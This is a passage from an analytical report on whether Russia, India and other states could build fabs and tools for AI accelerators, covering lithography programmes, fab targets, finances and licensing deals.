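Chipmaking falls partly on each side of that divide. Yield is easy to verify because a chip either works or doesn't, but each result takes weeks. If a 28nm wafer has 40 layers and each takes a day and a half, the wafer spends two months in the fab, and engineers can run only six full rounds of trial and correction a year. They can learn faster by testing some steps separately and running many variations at once. AI could reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing better variations and learning more from each result,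 but it couldn't make a furnace heat a wafer faster.

There is good evidence that know-how can matter a great deal once the machines are in place. In a 2021 CSET survey that the AI Futures Project cites, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in making chip tools, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The AI Futures Project also credits Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC, with raising SMIC's 14nm yield from 3% to 95% in less than a year. By a simple formula relating yield to defects, that means cutting the defects per chip about 70-fold. An AI that could do what Liang did would be worth more to a newcomer than almost any machine it could buy. But Liang had a finished fab, foreign tools and a large staff, and he brought engineers with him.

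The effect on the whole project depends on how much of it is thinking:

time with AI = time spent on engineering / speed-up + time spent on everything else

If half of a ten-year project were engineering that AI could do ten times faster, the project would still take five and a half years. Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would take five years. The half-and-half split is a guess, and the share of engineering differs a good deal between the parts of the job.

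| Part of the job | What limits it | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the accelerator | Engineers' time and software | Most of it |
| Tuning the process | Rounds of test wafers | The number of rounds |
| Developing a new scanner | Optics, parts and trials in working fabs | Control software, simulation and fault-finding |
| Building and equipping the fab | Construction and deliveries | Planning, and little else without capable robots |
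| Testing chips for reliability | Weeks or months of running them under stress | Very little |

The AI Futures Project's lithography forecast, published five months before the timelines update, is fairly close to Kapoor and colleagues' view on this point. It predicts that physical experiments will keep limiting much of the work, while AI helps with the millions of lines of code in a lithography machine, with simulation and perhaps with automated laboratories. Some of this has begun. The programme of EIPBN (2026), a conference on making very small structures, includes automated electron microscopy for measuring patterns and a panel on combining AI with human effort in precision manufacturing. But the forecasters base their dates for Chinese scanners on ASML's history, when no such help existed, and they call AI's effect a large source of uncertainty. Their November views would be a reason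 to move those dates earlier, though it is hard to say by how much.

The disagreement makes little difference for 2030. Even if AI surpasses the best engineers in 2027, a state that then decides to build a fab still has to construct the plant and wait for machines, which took TSMC five years in Arizona. The disagreement could matter a great deal by the late 2030s, especially if robots can do the construction and make the parts. AI could then help most with the tasks that have kept newcomers out, such as diagnosing defects, servicing machines without the manufacturer, and copying a spare part from a worn one. States that already own some machines would benefit most.

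A state would also need access to such an AI. American companies own the strongest models and could refuse to serve a sanctioned fab. Models with downloadable weights are harder to withhold, but they can't have learned what the toolmakers and TSMC never published. A newcomer would have to use its AI to rediscover much of that knowledge by experimenting on its own wafers.

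## Russia and other sanctioned states: domestic tools for old processes

Russia has more reason to make its own chips than any other state except China. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the allied jurisdictions stopped selling it advanced chips and chipmaking machines, while the war increased its need for electronics. Russia inherited a large Soviet electronics industry and, together with Belarus, builds its own lithography machines. If any state other than China can satisfy the tools premise, it is probably Russia. But the machines Russia can build or keep running suit processes that were new between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, so it gains independence by accepting much lower quality.

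### What the fabs make, and on whose machines

Most Russian chipmaking takes place in Zelenograd, a district of Moscow that the Soviet Union developed as an electronics centre. The largest producer there, Mikron, is part of the Element group and makes chips on 200mm wafers down to 90nm, using processes it licensed from the European company STMicroelectronics long before the war. Russian fabs probably cannot make 65nm chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry* says they can. A 2014 attempt at 65nm with European partners was never completed, according to www1.ru's *New 65nm chip factory almost appeared in Russia*.

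Angstrem, an older neighbour, uses smaller wafers and much coarser processes. A separate company, Angstrem-T, tried to set up a 200mm fab with second-hand machines from the American chipmaker AMD, and went bankrupt. An arm of the state development bank VEB.RF bought its equipment and buildings, which a company called NM-Tech now runs.

NM-Tech says it has mastered 250nm and 130nm processes and is developing a 90nm one. Dexter (2026), a writer for the Russian technology site iXBT, reports in *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* that the company plans to reach 15,000 wafers a month in 2028. Its old AMD machines gave it a head start, but they need repairs, upgrades, spare parts and measuring equipment. Сорокина-Королева (2026) reports in *Сбер готовится выкупить зеленоградского производителя чипов «НМ-Тех»* that NM-Tech's revenue in 2024 was only 649 million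 roubles. The company was therefore probably selling very few wafers that year.

The best evidence of whose machines the fab uses is a loan agreement under which NM-Tech pledged its equipment as security in 2026. The equipment included ion implanters and ASML lithography machines, according to CNews' *Таинственный российский завод перезаложил свое оборудование для производства чипов на десятки миллиардов* (2026). The Belarusian state chipmaker Integral supplies Russia's arms industry and works at 350nm and coarser.

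Russian fabs are also the longest test so far of how chipmaking holds up after an allied cut-off. The rough bar for an independent supply was that a fab keeps most of its output for five years. Russia reaches five years in early 2027 and Mikron is still producing, which is better than you would expect from a strict reading of the allies' power over fabs. But intermediaries still bring restricted equipment into the country, with crucial machines costing 40–50% more, according to Tom's Hardware. The fabs also don't publish enough for outsiders to tell whether they have kept most of their output. Their machines are simpler than those in a 28nm fab, and many more of them exist worldwide to take parts from. Russia's experience is therefore fair evidence that a 130nm fab can survive an imperfect embargo, but weak evidence about a 28nm fab.

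AI chips would also compete for fab capacity with the other chips Russia needs. Konstantin Lapotko of the firm SNDGLOBAL, whom Dexter cites, estimates Russian demand for chips at 90nm and coarser at about 30,000 wafers a month, while domestic fabs process about 8,000. Every wafer used for accelerators would displace microcontrollers or power chips that are already scarce. Even if NM-Tech used all its planned output for training chips like Nvidia's M40 but made at 130nm, a year's production would match only about 240 to 1,100 H100s.

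### The processors Russia lost

Before 2022, Russian companies designed much better processors than Russian fabs could make. TSMC made MCST's Elbrus processors and Baikal Electronics' Baikal processors at 28nm and, for the newest designs, 16nm. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Taiwan restricted chip exports to Russia and Belarus. The restrictions covered processors with clock speeds as low as 25 MHz, slower than a desktop computer of the early 1990s. TSMC stopped producing both lines.

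The best process still available in Russia was Mikron's 90nm, which fits about a tenth as much circuitry as 28nm into the same area. To move its designs to that process, MCST would have had to cut most of the cores and memory out of each chip.

Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors, so losing them did not directly deprive Russia of AI accelerators, but it did show that design was not the main obstacle. Module, a Moscow company, had designed a 28nm accelerator for neural networks, and it too relied on a foreign foundry. There seems to be no public record of a Russian fab making a modern AI accelerator.

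The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* overstates the article's evidence. Konstantin Trushkin, a deputy director of MCST, said his company hoped for such fabs between 2028 and 2030. MCST would be a customer of these fabs, not their builder. At the same event, Dmitry Gusev of the security firm InfoTeKS said his company had tried MCST's Elbrus processors six or seven years earlier and dropped them because too few people could adapt software to them. A Russian accelerator would have the same problem, since most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips.

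Russia also has gaps in packaging and memory. When Baikal Electronics tried packaging some of its chips in Russia, about half reportedly failed. NM-Tech is adding a packaging line (Dexter, 2026, *Компания «НМ-Тех», которая строит завод по производству 28-нанометровых чипов, запустит собственную линию*). Russia has no significant maker of DRAM, let alone high-bandwidth memory. Even a fab with entirely Russian machines would therefore need imported memory for its accelerators, unless they used only memory on the processor itself.

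### Replacing the machines

In 2024 Russia began a programme to replace foreign chipmaking equipment, with a budget of more than 240 billion roubles (about $2.5 billion at the time) for 110 research and development projects. It aims to replace about 70% of imported equipment and materials by 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia could make only 12% of the 400 tools its chip industry used when the programme began, or about 48. If every project succeeded and each produced one new tool, Russia could make about 158 of the 400, or about 40%.

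Even 70% would leave a fab exposed, because one with Russian lithography but foreign ion implanters would still stop when the implanters failed. The programme also covers 13 types of plasma equipment, 15 of measuring equipment, nine of packaging equipment and seven of wafer-making equipment. But nearly all the public detail concerns the lithography machines and the equipment for making photomasks.

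| Equipment | Developer | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350nm lithography machine | ZNTC and Planar | First delivery planned for December 2026 |
| 130nm lithography machine | ZNTC and Planar | Prototype built, acceptance tests planned |
| 150nm electron-beam writer | ZNTC | Prototypes in testing |
| Photomask equipment for 90–65nm | Planar | Most of it due in 2026, the rest in 2027 |
| 90nm scanner | None yet | Specification written, ministry choosing a contractor |

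ZNTC is the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre. Planar is a Belarusian company in Minsk that kept its engineering school from Soviet times. Roman Tinyaev of the consultancy Strategy Partners says Planar has the main skills in photomask equipment, while Russia orders the machines, integrates them and pays. Russia's domestic tools therefore depend partly on Belarus, although Belarus is a much safer supplier for Moscow than the Netherlands or Japan.

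ZNTC and Planar's 350nm lithography machine uses a solid-state laser, which should give more light for the same electricity than the mercury lamps in older machines of this class. It takes wafers up to 200mm and can print 43 an hour at that size, or 63 an hour at 150mm. It costs 392 million roubles before tax, and comparable foreign machines cost 40–60% more, according to *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (Dexter, 2026). Building one takes about 18 months from the advance payment.

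The 350nm machine is for power chips, car electronics and industrial parts. It prints an area of 22 × 22mm (484 square millimetres) at a time, which is too small for a die like the M40's (601 square millimetres). This limit hardly matters, since nobody would make AI chips at 350nm.

The first one will go to Mapper in Moscow, formerly the Russian subsidiary of a bankrupt Dutch company with the same name. Mapper makes tiny mechanical parts in silicon and processes at most 5,000 wafers a year. Even if each wafer needed ten exposures, the new machine could do a year's work there in about seven weeks. Mapper's use will show whether the machine works, but not how well it would hold up in a busy fab. The second machine is for a company in the Element group, where it might face a harder test.

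Accounts of progress on the 130nm lithography machine differ. On September 28, 2026, Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said that Russia and Belarus had built a prototype with its own excimer laser, a gas laser that emits pulses of deep ultraviolet light (Dexter (2026), in *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*). The same day, the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said only that development was nearing completion. He said that the laser had been tested and that acceptance tests of the whole machine would begin that autumn and finish by the end of the year (РИА Новости (2026), in *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров*). A week later, Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, reported that ZNTC was testing the machine internally.

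These accounts are consistent. A complete prototype existed by late September, but it had not passed acceptance tests, and no result appears to be public as of early December. The machine is therefore "finished" only as a prototype and is not yet a product that a fab could buy.

The official plan is to start deliveries in 2027, but Shilov considers volume production unlikely before 2029. The history of the 350nm machine supports his view. ZNTC announced that it had completed that machine in early 2025, and the first delivery comes nearly two years later. If the 130nm machine passes its tests at the end of 2026, a similar delay would put its first delivery in late 2028, and the buyer would only then begin to tune its process.

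The laser may be the most valuable result so far, because a fab cannot run a deep ultraviolet machine without one. Alikhanov said that only the United States and Japan also make lasers of this class, though he left out China, which has a maker of its own. The lens is harder to judge. If the laser emits at 248nm, the usual wavelength for 130nm chips, and k1 is an undemanding 0.40, the Rayleigh criterion gives:

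numerical aperture needed = 0.40 × 248 / 130 = 0.76

With the same laser and k1, printing 90nm features would require a numerical aperture of 1.10, which is impossible in air. For its 90nm scanner, Russia would therefore have to lower k1 by controlling the process more tightly, or build a 193nm laser and matching lenses. Each new generation needs new optics as well as finer mechanics, so 90nm would still be difficult after Russia reached 130nm.

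A fab that stays at 130nm seems to need a manageable number of machines. Suppose each wafer takes 25 exposures, of which 15 are coarse enough for the 350nm machine, and each machine runs 70% of the time. NM-Tech's planned 15,000 wafers a month would then need about ten 350nm machines, costing about 4 billion roubles in total. If the 130nm machine is as fast, seven of those could handle the other ten exposures. Russia can afford that, but it is less clear whether the machines will align layers well enough and run reliably for months, and whether their makers can build 17 of them in a few years.

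ZNTC's electron-beam writer works to 150nm design rules and can draw photomasks or write directly onto silicon, according to CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов* (2026). CNews learnt of the prototypes from a tender for transporting them. Making masks is the more practical use because writing whole wafers with a beam is slow.

The main machines in Planar's 65nm project make and check photomasks, though news reports have presented the project as equipment for making 65nm chips. *Чипы без ASML* (Dexter, 2026) lists a machine that draws the mask pattern for 90nm to 65nm processes, a laser that repairs small flaws, and several inspection tools. None of them prints a 65nm pattern on a wafer, but they would still fill a real gap. Manturov said that a photomask centre in Zelenograd was nearly ready and would move down to 28nm in stages, and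 that Russia had learnt to make about 60 critical materials in three years.

### The Academy of Sciences' 11.2nm machine

Russia's conventional lithography plans stop at 65nm, and there seems to be no public plan for a Russian immersion scanner. The Institute for Physics of Microstructures, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, proposes to skip immersion and go straight to a form of EUV.

ASML's EUV machines fire a laser at droplets of tin, which turn into a plasma that emits light at 13.5nm. The Russian design would use xenon instead of tin, and would use light at 11.2nm. Mirrors with alternating layers of ruthenium and beryllium would direct this light to the wafer. Each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light, and the reflections reinforce one another only near the wavelength that matches the layers' thickness. ASML's mirrors, which are made of molybdenum and silicon,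 would not work at 11.2nm.

The institute's roadmap has three stages, which Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* sets out.

| | 2026–2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 40nm | 28nm, perhaps 14nm | Below 10nm |
| Mirrors in the projection optics | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Overlay | 10nm | 5nm | 2nm |
| Exposure field | up to 3 × 3mm | 26 × 0.5mm | up to 26 × 2mm |
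| Wafers per hour | over 5 | over 50 | over 100 |

The institute has sensible reasons for the choice. With the same optics, 11.2nm light prints features 17% finer than 13.5nm light. Xenon gas leaves no metal debris, whereas tin can coat the mirrors and masks. EUV would also let Russia avoid immersion lithography and much of the multiple patterning that Chinese fabs rely on. The institute is aiming at small foundries, so its machines don't need to match the roughly 200 wafers an hour that ASML's print.

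Chkhalo's *New concept for the development of high-performance X-ray lithography* made the scientific case in 2024, drawing on the institute's long experience with this kind of optics. That experience is also a reason for caution. The paper cites the institute's 2011 work on an experimental EUV machine with a design resolution of 30nm, but 15 years later Russia has no production machine of this type.

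The rest of the world uses 13.5nm, so no one sells mirrors, resists or inspection tools for 11.2nm. Russia would have to develop all of them, along with the machines to polish the mirrors. Engineers elsewhere tried xenon around 2000 and gave it up because tin turned more of the laser's energy into 13.5nm light. Xenon does better near 11nm, which partly explains the unusual wavelength, but nobody has run such a source in a fab.

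The first stage would be of little use for large chips because its exposure field is only 3 × 3mm. A die the size of the H100's would need about 90 exposures joined almost perfectly at the edges. One layer on a 200mm wafer would take about 3,500 exposures, so processing five wafers an hour would require nearly five exposures a second, including the time to move the wafer.

The later stages also need far more light, because they use more mirrors and each one absorbs some of it. If each mirror reflects 65% of the light, two mirrors pass 42% and six pass only 7.5%. Going from two mirrors and five wafers an hour to six mirrors and 100 wafers an hour would take a source about 110 times as powerful, if everything else stayed the same. ASML spent most of the 2010s making its own source bright enough, with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

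The institute's dates are hard to believe because they have Russia finishing before China, which has many more engineers and a large home market. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to support large-scale production before 2037.

A late or partial success could still matter to a treaty. If 12 layers of a 28nm wafer needed fine printing, one second-stage machine at 50 wafers an hour could handle about 3,000 wafers a month. About 2,200 wafers would be enough for the M40-type cards in a training run of 10^25 operations. Even a commercially unviable machine could print those in about three weeks, if Russia had everything else a 28nm fab needs.

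### Targets and results

The government and the companies have set a series of targets for newer processes.

| Process | Target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 65nm | Develop the process with European partners (2014) | Not completed |
| 65nm | Build a 300mm fab, code-named Volga, in Tatarstan | Frozen for lack of money |
| 90nm or 65nm | Have a Russian lithography machine by 2030 (set in 2024) | Specification for a 90nm scanner only |
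| 28nm | Produce chips by 2030 (set in 2022) | No working fab |
| 28nm | Produce chips by 2027 (set in 2023) | No working fab |
| 28nm | Start with 55–40nm and reach 28nm five years later (reported in June 2026) | Fab under construction |
| 14nm | Produce chips by 2030 (set in 2023) | Replaced by a later date |
| 14nm | Finish a 300mm fab by 2036 (reported in October 2026) | Preparatory work to start in 2027 |

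The June 2026 target, reported in Dexter's *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (2026), is for 28nm production in 2031 at the earliest. It probably refers to the 300mm fab that NM-Tech is building. The latest 14nm target, reported in CNews' *В России построят три новых микроэлектронных фабрики* (2026), is for a separate fab with its own timetable.

In the three years after 2023, the date for 28nm slipped by at least four years and the date for 14nm by six. The government may have set the old dates in the mistaken belief, which Tom's Hardware suggests it still held in 2023, that it could get advanced machines from the world's leading toolmakers. The new dates are more realistic, but it is still unclear where the machines will come from. A line at 55–40nm needs better scanners than any Russia expects to build by 2030, so NM-Tech would have to find them abroad, most plausibly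 in China.

Russia has done better with its targets for tools. The 2024 programme called for 350nm and 130nm lithography machines and a 150nm electron-beam writer by the end of 2026, and all three exist at least as prototypes. Russia seems able to reproduce 1990s machines roughly on schedule. It fails when it tries to build fabs for newer processes, which need hundreds of machines that it cannot make or easily buy.

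### Money and debts

In September 2026 Sberbank sent the government a strategy for a United Microelectronics Company that would bring the main chipmakers together. The plan calls for 1.101 trillion roubles by 2036, or about $12 billion at the exchange rate of late 2024, according to *Триллион рублей на чипы* (Dexter, 2026). Of this, 1.031 trillion roubles would go into production, 50 billion into chip design and development, and 20 billion into a fund for new technologies.

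The plan puts much of its spending early, with 142 billion roubles for 2026, 170 billion for 2027, 161 billion for 2028, 196 billion for 2029 and 101 billion for 2030, but only 262 billion in total for 2032 to 2036, when the 14nm fab would be built. That last sum is under $3 billion at the same rate, and it would also have to cover other projects. SMIC budgeted about $10 billion for its 14nm fab in Shanghai, when it could still buy most foreign machines freely. Either the Russian fab will be very small or the plan does not yet pay for it.

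Some of the funding is in place. Sberbank's Integral Systems, the company at the centre of the merger, increased its capital by 110 billion roubles to 154.6 billion, according to CNews' *Микроэлектронная мегакорпорация России обогатилась на 100 миллиардов* (2026). It will also receive the proceeds of a new levy on electronics, which took effect on December 1, 2026 (Теляшев (2026), in *РФ сформирует объединенную микроэлектронную компанию*).

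The planned products have little to do with AI, however. Sberbank's strategy sets targets of up to 65% of the Russian market in power electronics, up to 80% in "special" products, which usually means military ones, and up to 15% in chips for transport, industry and cities. Computing equipment is only a possible later addition. These spending priorities suggest that AI accelerators are not the state's main goal.

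The existing companies are in poor financial shape:

- **Angstrem** lost 112 million roubles in the first half of 2026 and owes VEB.RF 238 billion, according to CNews' *Стратегический производитель чипов ушел в многомилионный убыток* (2026). Its assets are worth about 9 billion. Much of the debt seems to come from its guarantee of Angstrem-T's loans.
- **Mikron** has pledged property and equipment for 11.6 billion roubles of loans, most of which went to refinance older ones (CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026)).
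- **Element**, Mikron's parent, borrowed 8.6 billion roubles from Sberbank while its revenue was falling. People who spoke to CNews linked the loan to a shortage of money for a power electronics plant (CNews' *Главный микроэлектронный холдинг России занял 8,6 млрд у структуры Сбербанка* (2026)).
- **NM-Tech** had net assets of about 239 billion roubles on its books for 2024, but one person familiar with Sberbank's planned purchase put its value at 19 billion.

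Element's Volga project needed tens of billions of roubles, which the company never raised. Sberbank's trillion roubles could fund the project, since the bank agreed to buy a large stake in Element.

These companies will probably survive debts that would close most private ones, because their main creditors are state banks and the government classes Angstrem as strategic. In November 2026 Angstrem's creditors were due to consider moving its assets into a new company free of the old debts, according to CNews' *Имущество знаменитого завода «Ангстрем» выведут в чистое АО* (2026). Angstrem-T's machines also survived its bankruptcy and ended up with NM-Tech. The debts are evidence of how little Russia has got for its money. VEB.RF lent for a 130nm and 90nm fab in 2008, and the fab's new owner doesn't expect to reach full capacity until 2028.

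### Iran and North Korea

There is much less reliable information about Iran and North Korea, and no solid public evidence that either makes chips even at 130nm. Iran has capable chip designers and some research clean rooms at its universities. Its officials occasionally announce home-made chips, but these claims are hard to assess unless they name the fab and the process. North Korea reportedly set up a pilot plant for integrated circuits in Pyongyang in the 1980s with United Nations development aid. The plant's process was decades behind today's and better suited to simple electronics than to computers.

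Iranian and North Korean weapons give firmer evidence. Ukrainian intelligence removed 52 components from an Iranian Shahed-136 drone and traced 40 to American companies and the rest to firms in other countries. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. Drones and missiles mostly use old, simple chips, which a sanctioned state would have good reason to make at home if it reliably could. Imports may have been cheaper, so the foreign parts don't rule out a working fab in either country, but they make a hidden capacity to produce AI accelerators very unlikely.

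Either country would probably need outside help to build a useful fab. Russia could eventually offer its 350nm machine, which takes old wafer sizes and costs only a few million dollars. The machine could help them make parts for drones and missiles but would bring them no closer to making AI chips.

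## India: a licensed fab on mature nodes

India is buying modern chipmaking machines from the allied jurisdictions, along with a manufacturing process, training and many of the chemicals, whereas Russia is building old types of machine at home. India's first large fab should eventually make better chips than any fab in Russia, but it will depend on companies in several allied countries for as long as it runs.

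### The fab at Dholera

Tata Electronics, part of the Tata conglomerate, is building the fab at Dholera in the western state of Gujarat. ASML (2026) puts the planned investment at $11 billion. At full capacity the fab would process up to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*. India has had a state-owned fab in Mohali since the 1980s, but it is small and makes 180nm chips, mainly for the space programme.

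Tata had never made chips, so it licensed manufacturing processes from PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. In a deal like this, the licensor typically hands over the settings for each step and the design rules that customers must follow, then helps start up the line. Tata's licence covers 28nm, 40nm, 55nm, 90nm and 110nm. The planned products are power-management chips, display drivers, microcontrollers and some logic for high-performance computing. They include no memory, although PSMC makes DRAM in Taiwan.

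Foreign suppliers would find it harder to withdraw know-how than spare parts. By February 2026 Tata had sent about 200 people to train at PSMC and had hired executives from Intel and GlobalFoundries. But a fab this size probably needs a couple of thousand staff, so most will have to learn at Dholera. In its first year or two the fab would be about as vulnerable to a cut-off as the Chinese start-up Fujian Jinhua was. Once it had a working process and experienced staff, it might keep running for a while after a cut-off, as YMTC did.

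In May 2026, ASML agreed in a memorandum of understanding to equip the fab with lithography machines and help train its staff. ASML's announcement gives no models, quantities or delivery dates. webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) lists more partners that Tata announced in September.

| Partner | Planned role | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm (Japan) | Build a materials plant at Dholera | Rs 700 crore (roughly $75 million), in phases |
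| Sumitomo Chemical (Japan) | Supply photoresists and high-purity chemicals | Agreement to explore supply |
| Kelington (Malaysia) | Install critical infrastructure in the fab | Partnership announced |
| Nexperia (Netherlands, with a Chinese owner) | Have power transistors made at the fab | Preparing for production |
| L&T Semiconductor (India) | Have its chips made and packaged | Joint study |

Several of these deals commit the companies to less than the headlines suggest. Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Sumitomo Chemical to boost India’s chip supply chain* (2026), for example, describes the Sumitomo deal as a memorandum to explore collaboration. Sumitomo will also look into making the materials in Gujarat. Local production would help if imports were cut off, but a resist plant in Gujarat might still need ingredients from Japan.

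Nexperia's products are MOSFETs, transistors that switch electric power on and off. They lack the dense wiring of a processor. Making them would give Tata a customer and practice in running a fab, but little experience making large logic chips.

### A later start on an older process

In February 2026, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected the first chip from Dholera that December. In July he said commercial production would start in mid-2028, according to TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Tata had earlier aimed for commercial production by the end of 2026, so the delay is about a year and a half. On December 3, 2026, webindia123 reported that construction was at an advanced stage and that Tata's managers considered the fab on track.

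The new date looks more realistic than the old one. Tata broke ground in March 2024, and fabs typically take four to five years to start production, according to *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026) by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

Bloomberg's sources also said that the fab would rely mainly on 90nm at first. Tata replied that it had always planned to start with 55nm and 90nm and add 28nm later. PSMC said that technology transfers usually begin with the more mature processes, which makes sense because a new team can find its mistakes more easily on a simpler process. ASML's announcement in May had listed all five processes, so the range predates July. The order is harder to reconcile with an earlier statement by Tata's chairman, noted by Outlook Business, that 28nm was the starting point of the group's semiconductor journey.

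The order in which the fab introduces its nodes affects how soon it could matter for AI. If 28nm production follows a year or so after the opening, it will start in 2029 or 2030, and volumes will take longer to build up. Until then, even if the fab ran at full capacity and made only training chips like Nvidia's M40 at 90nm, a year's output would match about 6,000 to 20,000 H100s. India already has more than that, with over 45,000 GPUs in the government's shared computing programme by June 2026, according to *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB.

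Starting at 90nm also postpones the fab's dependence on a Dutch export licence. Chipmakers can print 90nm, and usually 55nm, with dry scanners, but from about 40nm down they generally need immersion scanners, which require the licence. The Dutch government will therefore have the most influence over the fab when Tata prepares to make the chips most useful for AI.

### One silicon fab and nine packaging plants

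India's first chip programme, Semicon 1.0, began in 2021 with a budget of Rs 76,000 crore (a crore is 10 million). By July 2026 the government had approved 12 projects: one silicon fab, one silicon carbide fab for power chips, one plant for gallium nitride displays, and nine packaging plants, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. Tata's fab is the only one of the 12 that will make silicon logic chips. It accounts for about 55% of the planned investment. The government agreed to pay up to half the fab's cost, and paying the full half would use about 60% of the Semicon 1.0 budget.

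Headlines about Indian chip plants opening are mostly about packaging. Indian Infrastructure's *Semicon 2.0 to target 7nm-3nm chip technologies* lists the first three plants to begin commercial production in 2026: Micron's in February, Kaynes's in March and CG Power's in July. By September there were five, according to Hindustan Times' *Beyond the fabs* (2026). All five must be packaging plants, because no other kind was ready. Micron's plant packages and tests memory dies that the company makes abroad, so it doesn't give India a supply of DRAM.

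Most of this packaging is also too simple for AI accelerators. The project closest to what they need is probably a plant in Bhubaneswar, where a subsidiary of the American company 3D Glass Solutions plans to package chips on glass. It broke ground in April 2026, according to the India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that runs the programme. The plant could give India useful experience, but an accelerator would still need HBM from one of the three foreign suppliers.

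### Semicon 2.0 and the race to 3nm

In July 2026 the Indian cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees (roughly $14 billion). The program covers chip design, machines and materials, new fabs, packaging, research, and training. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the government planned to add four or five fabs (Yadav 2026, *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0*).

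The government will pay 40% of the capital cost of a silicon fab, down from 50%. The India Semiconductor Mission doesn't require any particular node, but each fab must process at least 40,000 wafers a month, and the applicant must own or have licensed a production-ready process. Subsidising three more fabs as expensive as Tata's at 40% would take 86% of the budget for all six parts of the programme, and a fourth would exceed it. Most of the new fabs would therefore have to be cheaper than Tata's.

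The minister's ambitions go much further. In early 2026 Vaishnaw said India would be able to manufacture at 3nm by 2032 and 2nm by 2035, according to Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0*. NITI Aayog's roadmap, published that May, sets much more modest targets.

| | Vaishnaw | NITI Aayog |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced fab | 3nm by 2032, 2nm by 2035 | One fab at 14–7nm |
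| Domestic supply | Able to design and make the chips for 70–75% of Indian applications by 2029 | 15–25% of Indian demand by 2030 and 35–50% by 2035 |
| World position by 2035 | Among the top four semiconductor nations | Among the top three locations for packaging |

NITI Aayog's roadmap advises India to "pivot away from the catch-up game in the foundry race" and specialise in packaging, design and materials such as silicon carbide. This is mainly because a 3nm fab costs over $15 billion, India lacks engineers with manufacturing experience, and customers would need years to trust Indian-made chips. These obstacles are real, but some of the roadmap's advisers work for companies that have more to gain from Indian designers and packaging plants than from a new foundry. They include the heads of Intel's and Micron's Indian operations and of AMD's site in Bengaluru.

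The roadmap leaves some room for advanced chips. Its chapter on wafer fabrication recommends two or three fabs at 28–65nm, two for specialised analogue chips, two for silicon carbide and gallium nitride, and one at 14–7nm. The 14–7nm fab would meet a "strategic national requirement, rather than volume parity". Krishnan, from Vaishnaw's ministry, wrote a foreword welcoming the roadmap.

Government documents have been more cautious than the minister, Vaishnaw, was at the start of the year. The cabinet classed advanced nodes as research, with the first fabs still at 28nm to 110nm. By August, Indian Infrastructure was reporting that Vaishnaw aimed to develop processes between 7nm and 3nm over the next eight years, which moves the end date to 2034.

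Even that would be hard to meet. The government opened applications for Semicon 2.0 on November 6, 2026. If it approved a fab in 2027 and construction took the usual four to five years, production would start in 2031 or 2032. A newcomer would have no time to master a simpler process first. To make 3nm chips by 2032, India would almost certainly need TSMC, Samsung or Intel to build and run the fab, and to commit to it soon.

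Japan's example partly supports the minister's optimism. Rapidus, founded in 2022, licensed IBM's 2nm technology and plans mass production in 2027, though no Japanese company had made logic chips anywhere near that node. NITI Aayog puts the Japanese government's support for Rapidus at over $6 billion. But Rapidus can hire from Japan's large chip industry, and many of its suppliers are Japanese. India would have to import nearly all the machines and much of the expertise.

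### What a 7nm fab would need

A 7nm fab would change India's position much more than Dholera will. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third of an H100's speed. Its die measures 826 square millimetres. Using the simple formulas for dies per wafer and yield, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre:

62 dies per wafer × 44% yield × 0.32 ≈ 8.6 H100-equivalents per wafer

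A fab at Semicon 2.0's minimum of 40,000 wafers a month could therefore make chips worth about 4 million H100s a year. For 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, 1,000 wafers a month would be enough. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre it would take about 26,000. The A100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, against 35 for the 28nm M40, so electricity would no longer be the main obstacle. (Some of that gain comes from the A100's newer design.)

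PSMC can't provide the process for a more advanced fab, because its licence to Tata ends at 28nm. Transistors at 28nm are usually flat, with the gate that switches them lying on top. At 14nm and below, chipmakers use FinFETs, in which the channel stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. This reduces leakage, but the fab has to etch millions of nearly identical fins and coat them evenly. The fab would also need to print many layers in several passes with immersion scanners, as SMIC does, or buy EUV machines.

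India would have more choice of licensor at 14nm than at 7nm.

| Possible source | Most relevant technology | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | 14nm and 12nm | Abandoned its own 7nm process in 2018 |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 14nm | Has no 7nm process |
| Samsung | 14nm, 7nm and below | Needs South Korean approval to export the technology |
| Intel | 7nm-class and below | Has mostly kept its processes in its own fabs |
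| TSMC | 7nm and below | Builds fabs it controls instead of licensing to rivals |
| IBM | Research processes down to 2nm | Has no fab running them in volume |
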